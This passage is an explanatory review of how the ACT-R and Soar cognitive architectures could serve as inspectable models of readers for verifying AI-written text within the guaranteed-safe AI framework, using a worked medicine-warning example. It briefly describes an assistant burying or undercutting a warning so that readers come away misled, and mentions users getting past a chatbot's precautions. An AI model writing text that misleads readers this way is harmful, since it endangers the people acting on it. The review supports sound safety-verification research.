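# ACT-R and Soar as inspectable models of readers for checking AI-written text

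## What would a model of the reader have to do to help verify AI-written text?

ACT-R and Soar are computer programs that simulate human thinking. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to explain experimental results, such as how long people need to recall a fact. Soar's developers have put at least as much effort into building general problem-solving agents. Both are cognitive architectures, which supply the parts of a simulated mind that stay the same from one task to the next: the memories, the mechanism that selects each mental step and, in ACT-R, the time each step takes. To model a particular task, a researcher adds the knowledge a person would bring to it, mostly as facts and if-then rules (called production rules), and runs the program. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) gives three reasons for working this way. The architecture combines well-tested psychological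 findings in one theory, it keeps modellers from inventing implausible minds, and the running program produces behaviour to compare with that of people who did the same experiment. The two systems also have much in common. A 2017 synthesis of ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, separates working memory from long-term memory and both from perception and movement. *COGENT* (2026), which describes a simulator of computer users, draws on this synthesis.

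Such a program might also stand in for a reader. People act on instructions, summaries and advice written by language models, so whoever deploys these models may want to know what a person will take from a text before it goes out. A reader model is any program that takes a text and a description of a reader and predicts what that reader will understand, believe, remember or do. How good the model has to be depends on what the check must establish. The most demanding standard comes from a research agenda called guaranteed-safe AI.

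### Guarantees about words and guarantees about readers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system as guaranteed safe when it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs cause. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, by a proof or by a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper argues that ordinary testing finds failures without bounding how many remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. The paper traces the three-part design to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. That program was also an early simulation of human thought,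 and Newell later helped create Soar.

An invented example makes the parts concrete. A patient asks an assistant how to take a new medicine, and the assistant writes:

> Take one white tablet every morning with food. Do not take it with the blue capsules. If you miss a morning, skip that dose.

The patient already has the blue capsules in a drawer. The text meets its specification if this reader, asked a day later, does not believe the combination is allowed.

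A specification about the words alone could require the text to contain a sentence that forbids taking the tablet with the blue capsules. A checker needs only the text to verify this. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a specification over inputs and outputs, and point out that without a world model it is the only kind anyone can verify. But a text can meet it and still mislead. The assistant could put the warning in the fortieth sentence of sixty, or follow it with a remark that most patients take all their medicines together at breakfast. The specification about belief concerns what happens in the patient's head, so the world model has to cover how reading these sentences affects a person who has those capsules in the drawer, and how much of that effect lasts until the next morning.

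In the formal version, a world model is a function *m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)) that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. For the medicine instruction, the starting state includes what the patient knows and owns, the action is the text, the next state is the patient's memory a day later, and the observation is the patient's answer to the question. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) together with the world model. Here the number could be the highest probability, across the set of distributions, that the patient answers "yes, I can take them together". The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if it falls in a permissible range, say below one in a thousand.

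Even a specification this small needs careful wording. A patient who has forgotten the whole instruction satisfies it, because someone with no opinion does not believe the combination is allowed. So does a patient whom the text has scared out of taking any tablets. Belief a day later is also a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to stop tracking what they stand for once a system optimises for them.

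### Where a hand-written reader falls on the scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would give if someone built it successfully. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the patient.

| Level | World model | For the patient reading the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data | The assistant's learned habits of clear writing |
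| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that answers as if it were the patient |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A system that proposes many theories of the reader and gives due weight to published psychology |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An ACT-R or Soar model whose rules and numbers psychologists have checked |
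| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | A reader derived from physics, which nobody has |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | In effect, a requirement on the words alone |

A hand-written reader model that experts have reviewed rule by rule belongs at Level 3. The paper is not quite consistent here, since it also puts models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. But its examples at those levels include aircraft controllers and particle-physics simulators, which are based on physical law. No account of reading is, so I see little room for a reader model above Level 3.

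The ranking also holds only if the models are accurate. An audit shows that experts understand a model's assumptions and find them reasonable, but it doesn't show that patients behave that way. A Level 3 model that predicts patients' behavior incorrectly protects them less than an accurate black box does.

### The doubt about modelling people, and the proposed way out

Dalrymple and colleagues call it "dubious" to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and add that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They conclude that there may be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

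The argument is strong against a model of everything people do, but weaker against one that predicts a single answer to one question about three sentences. Psychologists have built many models of that size. The argument is strong again once the model has to handle any text an assistant might write, because understanding such text can require knowledge of any subject. Even the medicine instruction requires the reader to know that "it" means the tablet, and that swallowing the capsule ten minutes later probably still counts as taking them together. Language models have much of this knowledge, but not as a list of rules that an expert could check.

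The paper's solution is to model people nondeterministically, in the computer-science sense. The model lists a set of possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. For the medicine instruction, the set might include a patient who reads everything, a patient who skips the second sentence, and a patient who remembers that the tablet and the blue capsules were mentioned together but forgets the "not". Anyone can read such a model, and it is correct as long as the list includes the real patient's behaviour.

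The drawback is that a patient who loses the "not" violates the specification under almost any wording of the warning, so the verifier rejects almost every text. To certify any text, the modeller has to exclude such patients or put an upper limit on how often they occur. Either step takes evidence about real readers, which the nondeterministic model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended the approach in an early 2025 post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann describes the goal as a sound overapproximation, which is a claim that is loose but true. An example is the claim that a temperature will stay below 50, which doesn't give its exact value. In another of the post's examples, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect a person doesn't require simulating the whole body, only showing that no viral protein can get the virus into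 a human cell. That guarantee would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The method works here because infection has to pass through one physical step. No such step is known for belief, since the patient can get the wrong idea about the capsules by misreading, forgetting or listening to a neighbour. A commenter asked for a sketch of "how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology", and that is still the right question to ask about the proposal.

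### What the agenda has said about readers since

Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers averages them out, and that it is not a promising route to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The exception for averages matters here because, if a million patients read the same instruction, "at most one in a thousand will come away with the wrong belief" is a claim about a population and doesn't require predicting any particular patient. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk against formal verification Ammann was answering, objected in the comments that advocates set natural language aside when they argue that the approach is feasible, then cite current and near-future AI when they argue that it is needed. That objection seems fair for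 AI-written text.

The largest programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, described a shift to a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, puts cybersecurity first and lists about forty possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to clinical trials. None of them is a model of a reader or of what anyone believes. In the thesis, people mainly write and audit specifications.

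Still, parts of the thesis would be useful for modelling readers. Its planned modelling language would accommodate nondeterministic models, and it describes specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If a patient already thought the capsules were fine before reading the text, such a specification would count only the wrong beliefs the text adds.

The general idea also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists world models with formal guarantees among its research areas. *AI and World Models* (2026) comes closer to modeling readers. It proposes surrounding a language model with a world model and a module for the common ground the language model shares with the user, and allowing only outputs whose risk (probability times severity) falls below a certified level. It describes building the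 common-ground module as a challenging research project.

### The nearest published systems

There appears to be no published proposal to use ACT-R or Soar to check what AI-written text does to its readers. The closest work is on nuclear control rooms. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps each step of an operating procedure onto the buttons and screens an operator would use. An ACT-R model then simulates the operator's visual search, memory retrieval and hand movements along that path to estimate the distribution of time required. A language model separately estimates the probability of a cognitive error. The system combines the two estimates, and if the risk is too high, the AI may only make suggestions, which a human must approve.

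This is the right overall structure, because a simulated person sits between the AI's proposal and its effect. However, the simulation covers only time and workload and does not predict what an operator comes to believe from reading. The evidence is also thin. Xiao and colleagues report a close match with human timings, but they recruited three graduate students, and the results section refers to six participants.

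In related work, *CoAX* (2026) and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) use cognitive models to study how well users understand explanations of an AI's decisions. *Bridging the cognition gap* (DeTerra, 2023), a master's thesis, applies ACT-R to AI-generated code.

### Six tests for a reader model

The requirements of the guaranteed-safe framework, together with what a deployer could actually use, suggest six tests.

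- It accepts arbitrary text. An assistant will not keep to sentences that a psychologist has already translated by hand into facts and features.
- It predicts beliefs or actions. Much research on reading measures how long people spend on each word, and a patient can read the warning at normal speed and still remember it backwards.
- It is accurate on people and texts that its makers did not fit it to. A model with a few adjustable numbers can often match one experiment after the fact. Simulators built from language models have their own trouble here: *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they breeze through inference and vocabulary questions that real pupils find hard.
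- It states its error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Treat each sentence as a step and set ε at 2 per cent, and the guarantee is 94 per cent for the three-sentence instruction and 13 per cent for a document of a hundred sentences.
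- An outsider can audit it. Someone other than the modeller should be able to find the assumption that makes the simulated patient remember the "not", and dispute it. Explicit rules also make formal proofs about the model possible, at least in principle.
- It is affordable. The alternative is to ask people. Google researchers, in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), used 4,563 participants to test 31 texts, about 147 for each, and found that simplified versions raised the share of correct answers by 3.9 percentage points. Nobody will do that for every reply an assistant writes. For one leaflet that a million patients will read, though, 147 volunteers may well cost less than building the model.

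## How does ACT-R predict what a person will remember and how fast they will respond?

ACT-R grew out of a theory of memory. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace it to a 1973 simulation called Human Associative Memory, and they judge that memory is still what it models best. That helps with the medicine instruction, because the specification depends on what the patient remembers a day after reading. ACT-R uses when a person met a fact and what they are thinking about now to calculate the chance that they will recall it and how long this will take. Its other parts determine when the simulated person searches memory and what they do with the answer.

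### The parts and the cycle

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe a mind that consists of modules, each with one kind of work. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module moves the hands, a goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do, and a declarative module stores facts. The unit of knowledge is the chunk, a single fact in the form of a few named slots with values. Once the patient has read the warning, declarative memory might contain this chunk:

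> kind: advice; action: take; item: white tablet; together with: blue capsules; status: forbidden

Each module passes its results to the rest of the system through a buffer, which holds one chunk at a time. Production rules can access only the buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this to awareness. People have a lifetime of memories, but at any moment they are aware only of the one they have just recalled.

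A rule's conditions describe a pattern in the buffers. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* classifies a rule's actions as changing a chunk in a buffer, sending a request to a module, or emptying a buffer. On each cycle, ACT-R compares the rules with the buffers and fires one that matches, which takes about 50 milliseconds. If several match, it fires the one with the highest utility, a number that changes with experience and includes random noise. Soar and at least two other architectures also put the shortest mental step at about 50 milliseconds.

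ACT-R predicts speed from the fact that its modules run side by side while its rules fire one at a time. In a 1997 experiment, Schumacher and colleagues trained people to press a key to indicate the position of a mark on a screen and to speak a response to a tone. The tasks took 279 and 445 ms on average when done separately, and 283 and 456 ms when done together. In Byrne and Anderson's ACT-R model of this experiment, the tone takes longer to register than the mark, so the two tasks need the rule system at different moments and almost never delay each other.

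### Reading the warning

An ACT-R model of reading needs rules that look at words, retrieve them from memory and fit them together. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2018), in *An extensible framework for mechanistic processing models*, built one for experiments in which people press the space bar to uncover each word of a sentence. The reader's vocabulary is a set of chunks in declarative memory, and the grammar is a set of production rules. The goal buffer holds the kinds of word or phrase the reader expects next, and the imaginal buffer holds the part of the sentence structure built so far.

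A model of this kind could read "Do not take it with the blue capsules" in the same way. By the time the simulated patient reaches "capsules", the goal buffer holds the expectation of a noun, because the rules that handled "the" put it there. Then:

1. A rule requests the location of the next word from the visual module.
2. A rule shifts attention to that location. The visual module takes about 85 ms to identify the string "capsules" and puts it in a buffer.
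3. A rule takes the string and requests a word chunk with that form from declarative memory.
4. Memory returns a chunk that gives the word's category and meaning, after a delay that depends on how often and how recently the patient has met the word.
5. A rule finds that the word is the noun the goal buffer expects, attaches it to the sentence structure and crosses off the expectation.

A rule handles the word "it" by making an extra memory request for something the text has already mentioned, and both the tablet and the food from the previous sentence are candidates. If memory returns the food, the patient concludes that food and the capsules must not be taken together, and does not form the intended belief. When the sentence ends, a final rule assembles the warning chunk. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson explain in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R* that finished goals enter declarative memory automatically,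 and that a chunk identical to an older one merges with it and strengthens it.

The four rules and the visual step above already take 285 ms, before any delay from memory. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's model follows linguistic theory closely, so it fires more rules per word than the default of 50 ms per rule leaves time for. They therefore estimated the firing time from people's reading times and got about 20 ms. They suggest that merging rules through practice might bring the figure back towards 50 ms. Until someone shows that it does, the 20 ms estimate is evidence against treating 50 ms as a constant, at least for reading.

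### From past readings to a chance of recall

Whether the patient can recall the stored warning depends on its activation, the number ACT-R gives a chunk to express how available it is. The part of activation that reflects past use is the base level:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−*d*))

Here *t*ⱼ is the time in seconds since the patient's *j*th encounter with the fact, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Each encounter adds an amount that shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. The equation is based on a 1991 study in which Anderson and Schooler found that this expression tracks the log odds that an item will occur again, given its past occurrences. The idea is that people can more easily recall what they are likely to need.

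If the patient read the warning 1,000, 100 and 10 seconds ago, the three readings contribute 0.032, 0.100 and 0.316. Their sum is 0.448, and its natural logarithm is −0.80. The latest reading supplies about 70 per cent of the sum.

ACT-R adds random noise to activation, and a retrieval succeeds only if the result exceeds a threshold τ. If *A* is the activation before noise and *s* the amount of noise, the probability of recall is

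*P* = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − *A*)/*s*))

and the time the retrieval takes is

*T* = *F* · e^(−*A*)

where *F* is a scaling factor in seconds. With a threshold of −1, *s* = 0.4 and *F* = 0.2, the patient has a 62 per cent chance of recalling the warning and needs 0.45 seconds to do it.

A day later, all three readings are more than 86,400 seconds old, and each contributes only 0.0034. Activation falls to about −4.6, and the chance of recall falls to about one in 8,000. With these settings, the patient would have to read the warning about 108 times to have an even chance of remembering it the next day.

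That forecast is not credible, because the parameter values are illustrative and the result depends heavily on them. If *d* is 0.3 instead of 0.5, recall after a day rises to 3.6 per cent. If the threshold is −4.6 instead of −1, it rises to about half. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and *F* have varied substantially from model to model, though they report a rough link between them, *F* ≈ 0.35e^τ. With a threshold of −1, this would make *F* about 0.13, and the first retrieval would take 0.29 seconds instead of 0.45. Whitehill (2013) complains in *Understanding ACT-R*, a tutorial for outsiders, that parts of the theory change from source to source without explanation, and gives the decay rate as an example.

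### Cues and rivals

What the patient is thinking about at the moment of recall matters too. Total activation adds the effect of the current context to the base level:

*A* = *B* + Σ *W*ⱼ(*S* − ln(fanⱼ))

Each element *j* of the current goal acts as a cue. *W*ⱼ is its share of attention, which is 1/*n* when there are *n* cues. The fan is the number of facts in memory that involve the cue, and *S* is a constant, often about 2.

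A patient who wonders whether to take the two medicines together has two cues, the tablet and the capsules. If the warning is the only fact the patient knows about either medicine, each cue adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the warning's activation. A day after reading, activation is then −2.6 instead of −4.6, and the chance of recall is about 2 per cent. If the patient knows three facts about each medicine, the two cues together add only 0.9, and the chance of recall drops to about 0.1 per cent. The model therefore implies that an assistant can make a warning harder to recall just by adding harmless background about the capsules.

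The recall formula above assumes that only one chunk fits the request. Taatgen and colleagues give the version for several candidates:

*P*ᵢ = e^(*A*ᵢ/*s*) / (e^(τ/*s*) + Σ e^(*A*ₖ/*s*))

Suppose the text also remarked that most patients take all their medicines together at breakfast, and the patient read this once, 10 seconds ago. Leaving the cues aside, the remark's activation is −1.15. With the same threshold and noise as before, a patient trying to recall the text's advice on combining medicines now retrieves the warning 49 per cent of the time, the remark 21 per cent, and nothing 30 per cent.

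ACT-R can also retrieve a chunk that only partly matches the request. It lowers each chunk's activation according to how much its values differ from the requested ones, so a question about blue capsules can retrieve an old instruction about white ones if that instruction is active enough. Psycholinguists use the same competition between chunks to explain why readers confuse similar nouns.

### The fan effect

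The fan term comes from an experiment that Anderson published in 1974. Participants memorised sentences that put a person in a place, such as "A hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. Participants then saw the studied sentences mixed with new pairings of the same people and places, and judged as fast as they could whether they had studied each one. They took about 1.11 seconds to accept a sentence whose person and place appeared nowhere else, and about 1.36 seconds when both appeared in three sentences. Anderson (1983) reports that times in this design also rose with the fan for the new pairings. Participants had learned all of the sentences, but the more facts they had learned about the hippie, the longer they took to confirm each one.

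In 1985 Pirolli and Anderson added practice by having participants judge the same sentences every day for ten days. Each person and place appeared in either one or three of the sentences. When Anderson and colleagues later fitted ACT-R to the results, they set *S* to 1.5 and divided attention equally among the person, the place and the word "in". They then estimated only *F*, at 890 ms, and a constant 597 ms for reading the words and pressing a key. The correlation between predicted and observed times was .986. It doesn't depend on those two estimates, because changing them only rescales the predicted times or adds the same amount to each.

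The shape of the curve follows from the equations. After *n* presentations the base level is roughly 0.5 ln(*n*) plus a constant, so retrieval time falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, and four times the practice halves it. A sentence whose person and place each have a fan of three has 0.73 less activation than one where both have a fan of one, so retrieval takes about twice as long at every stage of practice. The gap between them therefore narrows with practice but doesn't disappear. The participants showed this pattern, recognising high-fan sentences faster after practice than they had recognised low-fan ones at the start, with a substantial gap remaining after ten days.

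This is a strong result for a model with so few parameters left to adjust. But Anderson and colleagues call it "postdiction", because they fitted the model to data they already had. The result also describes averages over people who had drilled a few sentences for days, whereas a patient may read a leaflet once.

### Why practice makes people faster

Skills also speed up because people settle on quicker methods and stop needing some of the steps. ACT-R models the first change with utility learning and the second with production compilation.

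Utility learning changes which rule wins when several match. In the 2004 version, a rule's utility was *PG* − *C*, the probability that the rule leads to the goal times the value of the goal, minus the cost in time. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives the formula that replaced it. When a reward *R* arrives, every rule that fired recently has its utility updated:

*U* ← *U* + *a*(*R* − Δ*t* − *U*)

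Here *a* is a learning rate and Δ*t* is the time between the rule firing and the reward. Utility moves towards *R* − Δ*t*, so a rule gains more if the reward follows soon. The chance that a matching rule fires is e^(*U*ᵢ/*t*) divided by the sum of that term over all matching rules, where *t* is the amount of noise.

Suppose the patient has two rules for breakfast time, one for checking the leaflet and one for just swallowing the tablet. Skipping the leaflet does no harm, so both rules earn a reward of 10 when the patient gets on with the day, but checking takes 8 seconds and swallowing takes 1. Both utilities start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2. After each rule has fired once, checking has a utility of 0.4 and swallowing has a utility of 1.8. With noise of 1, the patient now skips the leaflet four times out of five.

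Because of the noise, ACT-R sometimes chooses the worse rule, as people do. In a 1964 experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants guessed which of two buttons would light up, and one lit up on 90 per cent of trials. Always choosing that button would have produced the most correct guesses, but people in such experiments tend to choose an option about as often as it is correct. The model that Anderson and colleagues fitted would have levelled off at choosing that button on 86 per cent of trials. The particular learning formula is less well supported, and the course notes say there is "no strong theory or evidence" for any one version.

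Production compilation merges two rules that fire in succession. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which people learn pairs such as "vanilla" and 7. At first, one rule requests the word's partner from memory and another types the result. The merged rule types 7 whenever the word is "vanilla", without searching memory. It takes over gradually because its estimated chance of success starts at zero. Each time the original two rules fire, that estimate moves 5 per cent of the way towards the estimate for the rule that the merged rule would replace, so it takes about 14 repetitions to get halfway. ACT-R never merges a rule that looks at a word with one that acts on what the word turns out to be, because the merged rule would then assume what the word is instead of reading it.

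For the patient, compilation would merge "recall the instruction, then follow it" into a single rule, "in the morning, take the tablet". The patient could then follow this rule without reading the leaflet or remembering what it said, so it can still fire after the pharmacist changes the instruction.

Anderson and colleagues combined all these mechanisms in a model of a simplified naval radar task. Sixteen people learned written instructions for identifying aircraft, then worked through twenty six-minute scenarios over two days. On average they identified 12 of a possible 32 aircraft in the first scenario and 30 in the last. The model started with the instructions as chunks, which it had to retrieve and interpret one at a time. The model's time between the last two keystrokes of an identification fell from 1.74 to 0.30 seconds. At first it failed to retrieve the location of the Save label,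 so it searched the menu, read the label and pressed the key. By the end, compilation had reduced these steps to a single request to the hand, and only finger speed limited the model's time. With either compilation or the learning of screen locations switched off, the model improved much less.

The model's improvement stayed close to the participants', although Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers from the data, the retrieval threshold and the 200 ms needed to understand a label. But the test avoided the hard part of simulating readers. The model could not process ordinary English, so the researchers rewrote the instructions in a restricted format. They also gave it perfect memory for those instructions. The model never looked at places with no information, while 51 per cent of the participants' eye movements went to such places. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*,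 used the same merging mechanism to model how people learn a simulated air traffic control task.

Response times alone can't show that a person goes through the same hidden steps as the model, but brain imaging gives some separate evidence. Qin and colleagues scanned people on the first and fifth days of learning an artificial algebra, and estimated that the time for each memory retrieval fell from 650 to 334 ms. Activity in a prefrontal region that ACT-R links to retrieval also fell with practice, and it did not rise on problems that need no retrieval according to the model.

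### What the architecture fixes and what the modeller supplies

In ACT-R, a buffer holds at most one chunk, only one rule fires at a time, and the equations keep the same form from model to model. The numbers in the equations range from values that rarely change to values that modellers estimate anew for each task.

| Quantity | Typical value | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one rule to fire | 50 ms | Default, but Brasoveanu and Dotlačil estimated about 20 ms for reading |
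| Time to identify an object | 85 ms | Default |
| Decay *d* | 0.5 | Default across many kinds of task |
| Activation noise *s* | 0.25 to 0.4 | Taatgen and colleagues give the lower figure, Anderson and colleagues the higher |
| Association constant *S* | 1.5 to 2 | Estimated within a narrow range |
| Retrieval threshold τ | No standard value; 1.0 in the radar model | Estimated for each task |
| Latency factor *F* | No standard value; 0.89 s for the practised sentences, 1.0 s in the radar model | Estimated for each task, or set from the threshold |

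The modeller writes the chunks and the rules, and these choices can affect the predictions more than the parameter values do. Memory returns the warning chunk given earlier either whole or not at all, so the simulated patient can forget the warning but can never remember that the text mentioned the two medicines together and lose the "not". A modeller who thinks real patients make that mistake could store two chunks, one for the pairing and one for the prohibition. If each has an activation of −0.80 and the noise affects them independently, the patient recalls the pairing without the prohibition 24 per cent of the time, even though the equations and parameters are the same as in the first model.

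The modeller also decides what happens when memory returns nothing. One rule might make the patient answer "I don't know", while another might make the patient reason that a doctor wouldn't prescribe medicines that clash, and answer yes. With the illustrative settings, recall is rare a day after reading, so this choice determines almost all of the wrong beliefs the model predicts.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of a model is a kind of parameter that modellers don't typically count, and they would like a system that takes the instructions for a task and configures itself. The radar model came close, since it built its own task rules through compilation, but only after the researchers had put the instructions into a form it could use.

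## How does Soar work, and what has it been built to read?

Soar's standard response to missing knowledge is to set up a subproblem and work on it with its ordinary rules, whereas an ACT-R modeller has to decide what happens when a patient's memory returns nothing. Newell created Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its purpose as building AI agents whose abilities approach people's, though some researchers have also used it to model human behaviour in detail. The largest Soar programs simulate military pilots, and one has more than 8,000 rules.

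### States, operators and preferences

Soar's working memory represents the agent's current situation as a network of small facts, such as "the capsules are blue", all linked to a node called the state. An operator is the unit of deliberate action, and it can be a physical act, a memory search or a step of reasoning. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and carry it out. Evaluation rules create preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that the agent should reject a particular operator. A preference can also be a number that estimates future reward. Soar learns these numbers from experience and uses them only when the other preferences leave the choice open.

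For a patient at breakfast with both medicines on the table, one decision cycle runs as follows:

1. New perceptions, and anything just retrieved from long-term memory, enter working memory.
2. All matching rules fire in parallel, in waves, until no more match. They propose taking the tablet alone and taking both medicines. If the patient has a rule against the combination, it rejects the second proposal.
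3. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. The rules for that operator fire and prepare a command to the hand.
5. The command goes to the motor system.

A proposal lasts only as long as the facts behind it, so if someone clears the capsules away, the proposal to take both disappears.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) treats one Soar operator as the counterpart of one ACT-R rule. But many Soar rules can contribute to one operator, so a Soar model can apply much more knowledge than an ACT-R model in the same 50 ms.

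### Impasses and the rules they leave behind

An impasse arises when Soar cannot choose an operator or cannot carry out the one it chose. It may be unable to choose because no operator is proposed, or because several are and it has no basis for deciding between them. Soar then creates a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original state. In the substate, Soar can search memory, plan ahead or simulate the result of an action, and it can reach further impasses.

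Suppose the patient has read the warning but has no rule against the combination. The two proposals tie. In the substate, an operator searches semantic memory, Soar's store of general facts, for advice on the two medicines. It finds the warning, and a rule then rejects the proposal to take both. This breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the substate.

Soar also learns from the episode by chunking. (Soar's chunks are learned rules, unlike ACT-R's, which are facts.) Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result to find which facts in the original state they depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Here the new rule would reject taking both medicines whenever the tablet and the blue capsules are on the table. The next morning the patient avoids the combination without searching memory.

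Soar can compress a whole subproblem into one rule and use it from then on, whereas ACT-R merges two rules at a time and the merged rule takes over gradually. People don't learn skills as abruptly as Soar does, and Laird reports that modelling human learning closely required changing Soar so that it had to learn a rule several times before using it.

A recent redesign of chunking ensures that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that reasoning can be wrong. If the patient had concluded in the substate that a doctor would never prescribe medicines that clash, Soar would still turn that conclusion into a rule.

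### An impasse in the middle of a sentence

*An Architecturally-based Theory of Human Sentence Comprehension* (Lewis, 1993) describes NL-Soar, the most thorough attempt to make Soar read. NL-Soar starts with 929 rules and more than doubles that number through learning. As each word arrives, its operators extend a syntactic tree, build a model of the situation the sentence describes, and work out which known things the words refer to.

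One of Lewis's examples begins "The doctor told the patient that". The next words could be the doctor's message, as in "that the tablet was safe". They could also describe which patient the doctor means, as in "that she was treating to skip a dose". NL-Soar proposes an operator for each reading. Lewis gives a rule that settles the choice from context: if "the patient" could refer to more than one person, prefer the reading that describes the patient. Lewis simply supplies the rule in this example. A reader without it could acquire it from an impasse:

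1. Rules propose both operators, and no preference separates them.
2. The tie creates a substate in which Soar has to choose.
3. An operator there checks the model of the situation and finds two patients.
4. A rule creates a preference for the descriptive reading, and Soar returns to the sentence.
5. Chunking turns the episode into a rule much like the one Lewis supplied.

Lewis estimates that this kind of deliberation adds at least a few hundred milliseconds to reading, and that a learned rule cuts the delay to a few tens of milliseconds. In the thesis, NL-Soar also learns a rule for a different ambiguity, in sentences that begin "The car examined".

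In the second example, the car is probably the thing someone examined, and a reader who thinks about it will see that. But if the reader has already learned to make the first noun the doer whenever the grammar allows, that habit settles the choice, no impasse arises, and Soar never uses what the reader knows about cars. Lewis calls this linguistic Einstellung, after the psychologists' term for applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit. NL-Soar's most interesting prediction for checking AI-written text may be that a patient can know enough to read a sentence correctly and still misread it. An auditor can then find the rule responsible in the model.

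### Which sentences NL-Soar finds hard

A garden-path sentence leads readers into a first analysis that they cannot easily undo. The classic case is "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced past the barn" describes the horse. NL-Soar pursues one analysis at a time and can repair it only locally, by detaching a phrase close to where the conflict appears. Two invented sentences about the medicine show what this allows:

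> You know the tablet should be swallowed whole.
>
> Before you eat the tablet should be swallowed whole.

In both sentences, NL-Soar first takes "the tablet" as the object of the verb before it. In the first, the clause that begins with "should" needs the same position after "know". NL-Soar detects the clash, detaches "the tablet" and makes it the subject of "should". In the second, "should" lacks a subject, but "the tablet" is inside the "before" clause, where the repair can't reach it. NL-Soar therefore predicts that readers will stumble over the second sentence but not the first. Lewis's example of the hard type is "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him".

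Deeply nested clauses are hard for another reason. NL-Soar can hold at most two phrases for each grammatical role while it reads the rest of their clauses, and some sentences require it to hold three subjects before it reaches their verbs. Lewis applied the theory to 118 constructions, 17 of them from languages other than English.

| Type of construction | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
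| Garden paths | I convinced her professors hate me | 29 of 31 |
| Ambiguities that cause no trouble | I know that dogs should play | 33 of 36 |
| Nested clauses people cannot follow | The dog that the man that the cat chased bit ran away | 17 of 20 |
| Nested clauses people can follow | The dog that the man bit ran away | 29 of 31 |

This is wide coverage for one set of mechanisms, and predicting the easy sentences correctly matters as much as predicting the hard ones. But the 92 per cent figure doesn't measure accuracy on new material, because similar sentences had shaped the theory. Lewis (1992), in *Recent developments in the NL-Soar garden path theory*, had already compared possible repair mechanisms by simulating them by hand on a corpus of garden paths and easier sentences. Lewis also worked out the predictions for other languages by hand, and the evidence that people find particular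 nested clauses hard or easy consists mostly of linguists' informal judgments. NL-Soar wrongly predicts a garden path for "When the boys strike the dog kills", a sentence that most participants accepted in a 1987 experiment by Warner and Glass.

The predictions are also yes or no. Lewis sets aside how severe each garden path is and asks only whether a reader who starts on the wrong analysis can repair it. This resembles the nondeterministic models of people proposed in guaranteed-safe AI. The drawback is that readers notice garden paths. The sentence seems ungrammatical, so the patient can read it again. A patient who mistakenly believes that the capsules are allowed has probably noticed no problem, and none of the 118 constructions tests for this kind of misreading.

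### Reading speed and memory for the text

Lewis also predicted reading speed without fitting any number to reading data. On 94 instructions to a simulated robot, containing 493 words, NL-Soar used 5.22 decision cycles per word. At 50 ms per cycle, that makes 261 ms per word, or about 230 words a minute, compared with about 240 for skilled readers. The match is encouraging but loose. The calculation assumes that the operators for grammar and meaning are already fully learned, although they were not in that run, and it leaves out the time needed to look up each word. The figure for skilled readers is a general average, not a measurement of people reading these instructions.

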